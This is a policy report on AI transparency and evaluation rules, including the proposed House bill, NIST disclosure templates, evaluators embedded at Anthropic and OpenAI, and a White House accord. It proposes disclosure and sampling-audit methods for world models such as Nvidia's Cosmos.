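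AI companies have asked for a single federal rule to replace several state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. H.R. 8094 has no clause that overrides state law, so as written it would add federal rules to the state ones. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8094 (119th) Legislative Design* shows that the bill was still in committee in August 2026.

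### Inspectors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that outside evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

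Anthropic's later agreement with METR separates the evaluator from the company more clearly. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't block their publications, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may tell readers whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

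OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that they lack the employee-level access Altman promised.

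The White House accord of 29 September calls for less access but has more participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not specify a common auditor or test method. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI audits, wrote in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors.

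The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. They could draw on OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An auditor of a world model such as Genie or Cosmos would need different tests from those used for language models.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Enforcement | Latest status |
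|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Reports | Developers of foundation models | None | Early examples in the 2024 index |
| NIST templates | Anyone who chooses to use them | None | Draft, with a revision to follow |
| Model Openness Framework | Developers that want a rating | None | In use since 2024 |
| Open Source AI Definition | Developers that call a model open source | None | Final version since October 2024 |
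| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | The largest developers, for example those with about $100 million in revenue | Penalties for false statements | Partly law in California |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Fines and possibly limits on releasing models | Proposal |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Widely used, very large or risky foundation models | FTC penalties | In committee in August 2026 |
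| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | None beyond their agreements | First teams chosen |
| White House accord | Six companies | None | Signed in September 2026 |

### Filling in two of the forms for Cosmos

The first Cosmos models are a useful test of these standards because Nvidia has published a lot about them but hasn't said where the training videos came from. The table shows what Nvidia would also have to disclose under the NIST default profile and under the House bill.

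| Information | NIST default profile | House bill | What Nvidia has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of the videos | Recommended | Yes, in a "sufficiently detailed summary" | Only that they include proprietary datasets and public internet videos |
| Amount of data | Optional | Yes, in broad terms | 20 million hours before filtering, about 100 million clips after it |
| Filtering | Recommended | Only as part of data governance | Five steps, in detail |
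| Training compute | No separate field under training | Yes | Number and type of chips, and the duration, for all models together |
| Licence for using the model | Required | No | The full licence |

Under the NIST profile, Nvidia could disclose less than it already has. The profile for models requires no information about training and at most recommends it. For Genie 3, Google could meet it with little more than a short description, the terms of use and a version number for the disclosure document. The EU's form, by contrast, has fixed questions that developers must answer.

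The House bill would require more disclosure but might not apply to Cosmos. The whole first family of Cosmos models used fewer operations than the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. The bill would still cover Nvidia if Cosmos met one of several other criteria, such as having more than 10 million users or downloads a month, or performing well at tasks that could seriously endanger public safety. A driving simulator might meet the public safety criterion, but the FTC would have to decide.

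The House bill also exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. If open weights were enough to qualify, Nvidia would not have to describe its video sources. The exemption would do much less harm if the FTC instead used Class I of the Model Openness Framework, because it would then apply only to developers that had released their training data, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its first OLMo model.

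Even if the bill applied, some of its questions would fit Cosmos poorly. One is about which languages a model supports, and the bill lists twelve topics, such as medicine, elections and loans, on which a model might give dangerous or inaccurate answers. No question covers how accurately a model predicts movement.

### Five fields for a world model

Both forms lack a proper place for five kinds of information. The additions in this table are this report's suggestions, not proposals by NIST or the bill's sponsors.

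| Addition | Closest NIST field | What the developer could publish | What it could show only to auditors or regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of people filmed | Consent procedures | Share of footage with identifiable people, how the company informed them, how to request deletion | Consent records and sample footage |
| Sensor and location data | Types of data | Types of sensor, countries and kinds of place, with hours for each | Exact routes and addresses |
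| Source of action labels | Annotation | Hours with recorded commands, human labels and inferred actions, with error rates | Samples of labelled footage |
| Error over long predictions | Evaluation metrics and results | Error after 1, 10 and 60 seconds on recordings the model has not seen | The test recordings |
| Permitted physical uses | Out-of-scope use | Machines, places and speeds that the developer has tested, and uses it forbids | Test logs and near misses |

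NIST's consent field applies when the method of collection would require informed consent. A company that films a street may decide that consent isn't needed and leave the field empty. Someone who walked past the camera then couldn't tell from the document whether the company had considered the question. However, the dataset profile does require developers to describe any personal information they know a dataset contains.

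The profile has a field for the period the data describes, and developers can say where they store and process the data. It has no field for where video was filmed, which matters for driving models such as Wayve's GAIA-1.

A network inferred the action labels for Genie 1, but a reader might not realise this from the field on annotation. Nobody labelled the footage by hand, so Google DeepMind could truthfully report that there was no annotation.

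**Error over time** needs figures for several durations because small errors can add up. Suppose a model turns the scene 0.2 degrees too far in every second it predicts. After one second, an object ten metres away is 3.5 centimetres out of place, which a robot might tolerate. After a minute, the scene is off by 12 degrees and the object by 2.1 metres. If a second model made errors of the same size but randomly to the left or right, it would typically be off by only about 1.5 degrees (0.2 × √60), or 27 centimetres, after a minute. A buyer who saw only the one-second error could not tell the two models apart.

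As for **physical uses**, a list of tested machines would be more helpful than World Labs' unclear clauses on high-risk uses.

NIST's draft lets anyone write a profile for a technical category of model. A profile can add fields to the template and make optional fields compulsory. A group of robot makers or a university could write one for world models without waiting for NIST.

Amy Zegart's proposal for government purchases and the EU's rules on simulated vehicle tests would help with prediction errors, but neither specifies what a developer should tell the people it filmed. Anthropic has announced a preview of a Model Hardware Standard for AI agents that control physical devices, but its stated purpose is safe operation, not disclosure.

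### Trade secrets, small firms and misuse

A company that has spent millions on robot recordings doesn't want to help rivals decide which recordings to make. The usual solution is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary while auditors and regulators see more. For example, the House bill would let the FTC receive sensitive information that does not appear on the public website.

Someone still has to decide which information belongs in which tier. NIST advises developers to leave proprietary information out of public documents and relies on their judgement of what is proprietary. The House bill would require a short justification for every redaction and allow redactions only for security, public safety or compliance with federal law, a list that does not include trade secrets.

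Anthropic's 2026 proposal allows companies to redact trade secrets, but the evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. This seems the best of the three arrangements because the evaluator would have read the redacted text.

Small firms have fewer staff to prepare disclosures. Richards (2025), writing to NIST for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for standards "grounded in operational realities". Amironesei and Dunietz report that many in industry expect a common format to reduce the time and expertise documentation takes. The House bill would give small and new businesses a template, meetings with an adviser and three months without penalties.

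Anthropic's proposals avoid the problem by exempting small developers, but size is a poor guide to physical danger. A firm with ten employees can sell a robot arm that breaks someone's wrist, even if the arm runs on a model trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. It might be fairer to link each duty to what a firm does, so that it answers the questions about consent when it starts filming people and the questions about physical uses when it sells a machine.

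Detailed documents can also help people with bad intentions. NIST acknowledges in its draft that evaluation results can be useful to attackers as well as buyers. World-model developers also need to protect location data, since a list of homes where robots have recorded could help burglars. They can publish the country and room type and show the addresses only to an auditor.

Known failures are harder to assign to a tier. If a delivery robot can't see glass doors in bright sunlight, a warning protects customers, but vandals could also use it to break the robot. Customers need the warning because they could trigger this fault by accident. If only a deliberate attack could trigger a fault, the developer could tell the regulator first and the public after repairing it.

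### Who checks the documents?

A developer can fill in every field and still be wrong or dishonest, but outside reviewers have already caught one weak argument. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review its case that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR (2026) published its conclusion that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support that case.

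Reviewers can't always publish without the company's approval. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer agreements with embedded evaluators limit the company's control over what they publish, but the teams are small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

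Six people could, however, check a narrower claim. Suppose Nvidia said it had permission for all its training clips but lacked it for 5% of them. If Nvidia's records showed where each clip came from, an auditor who checked 100 clips at random would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one used without permission.

The auditor would also need to know that the sample came from the real training set. An optional field in the NIST profile, which holds a signed list of file hashes, would help. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If Nvidia gave the auditor this list when it finished training, the auditor could later confirm that the clips matched it. The list would not prove that Nvidia had used no other videos, so the auditor would also have to compare it with the training records.

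OpenAI's new assessors will have access to some training data, but their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, not whether the company had permission to use the data. Under the White House accord, Google and Nvidia have promised to let an outside auditor assess their safety controls, but the assessment need not cover where the videos used to train their world models came from.
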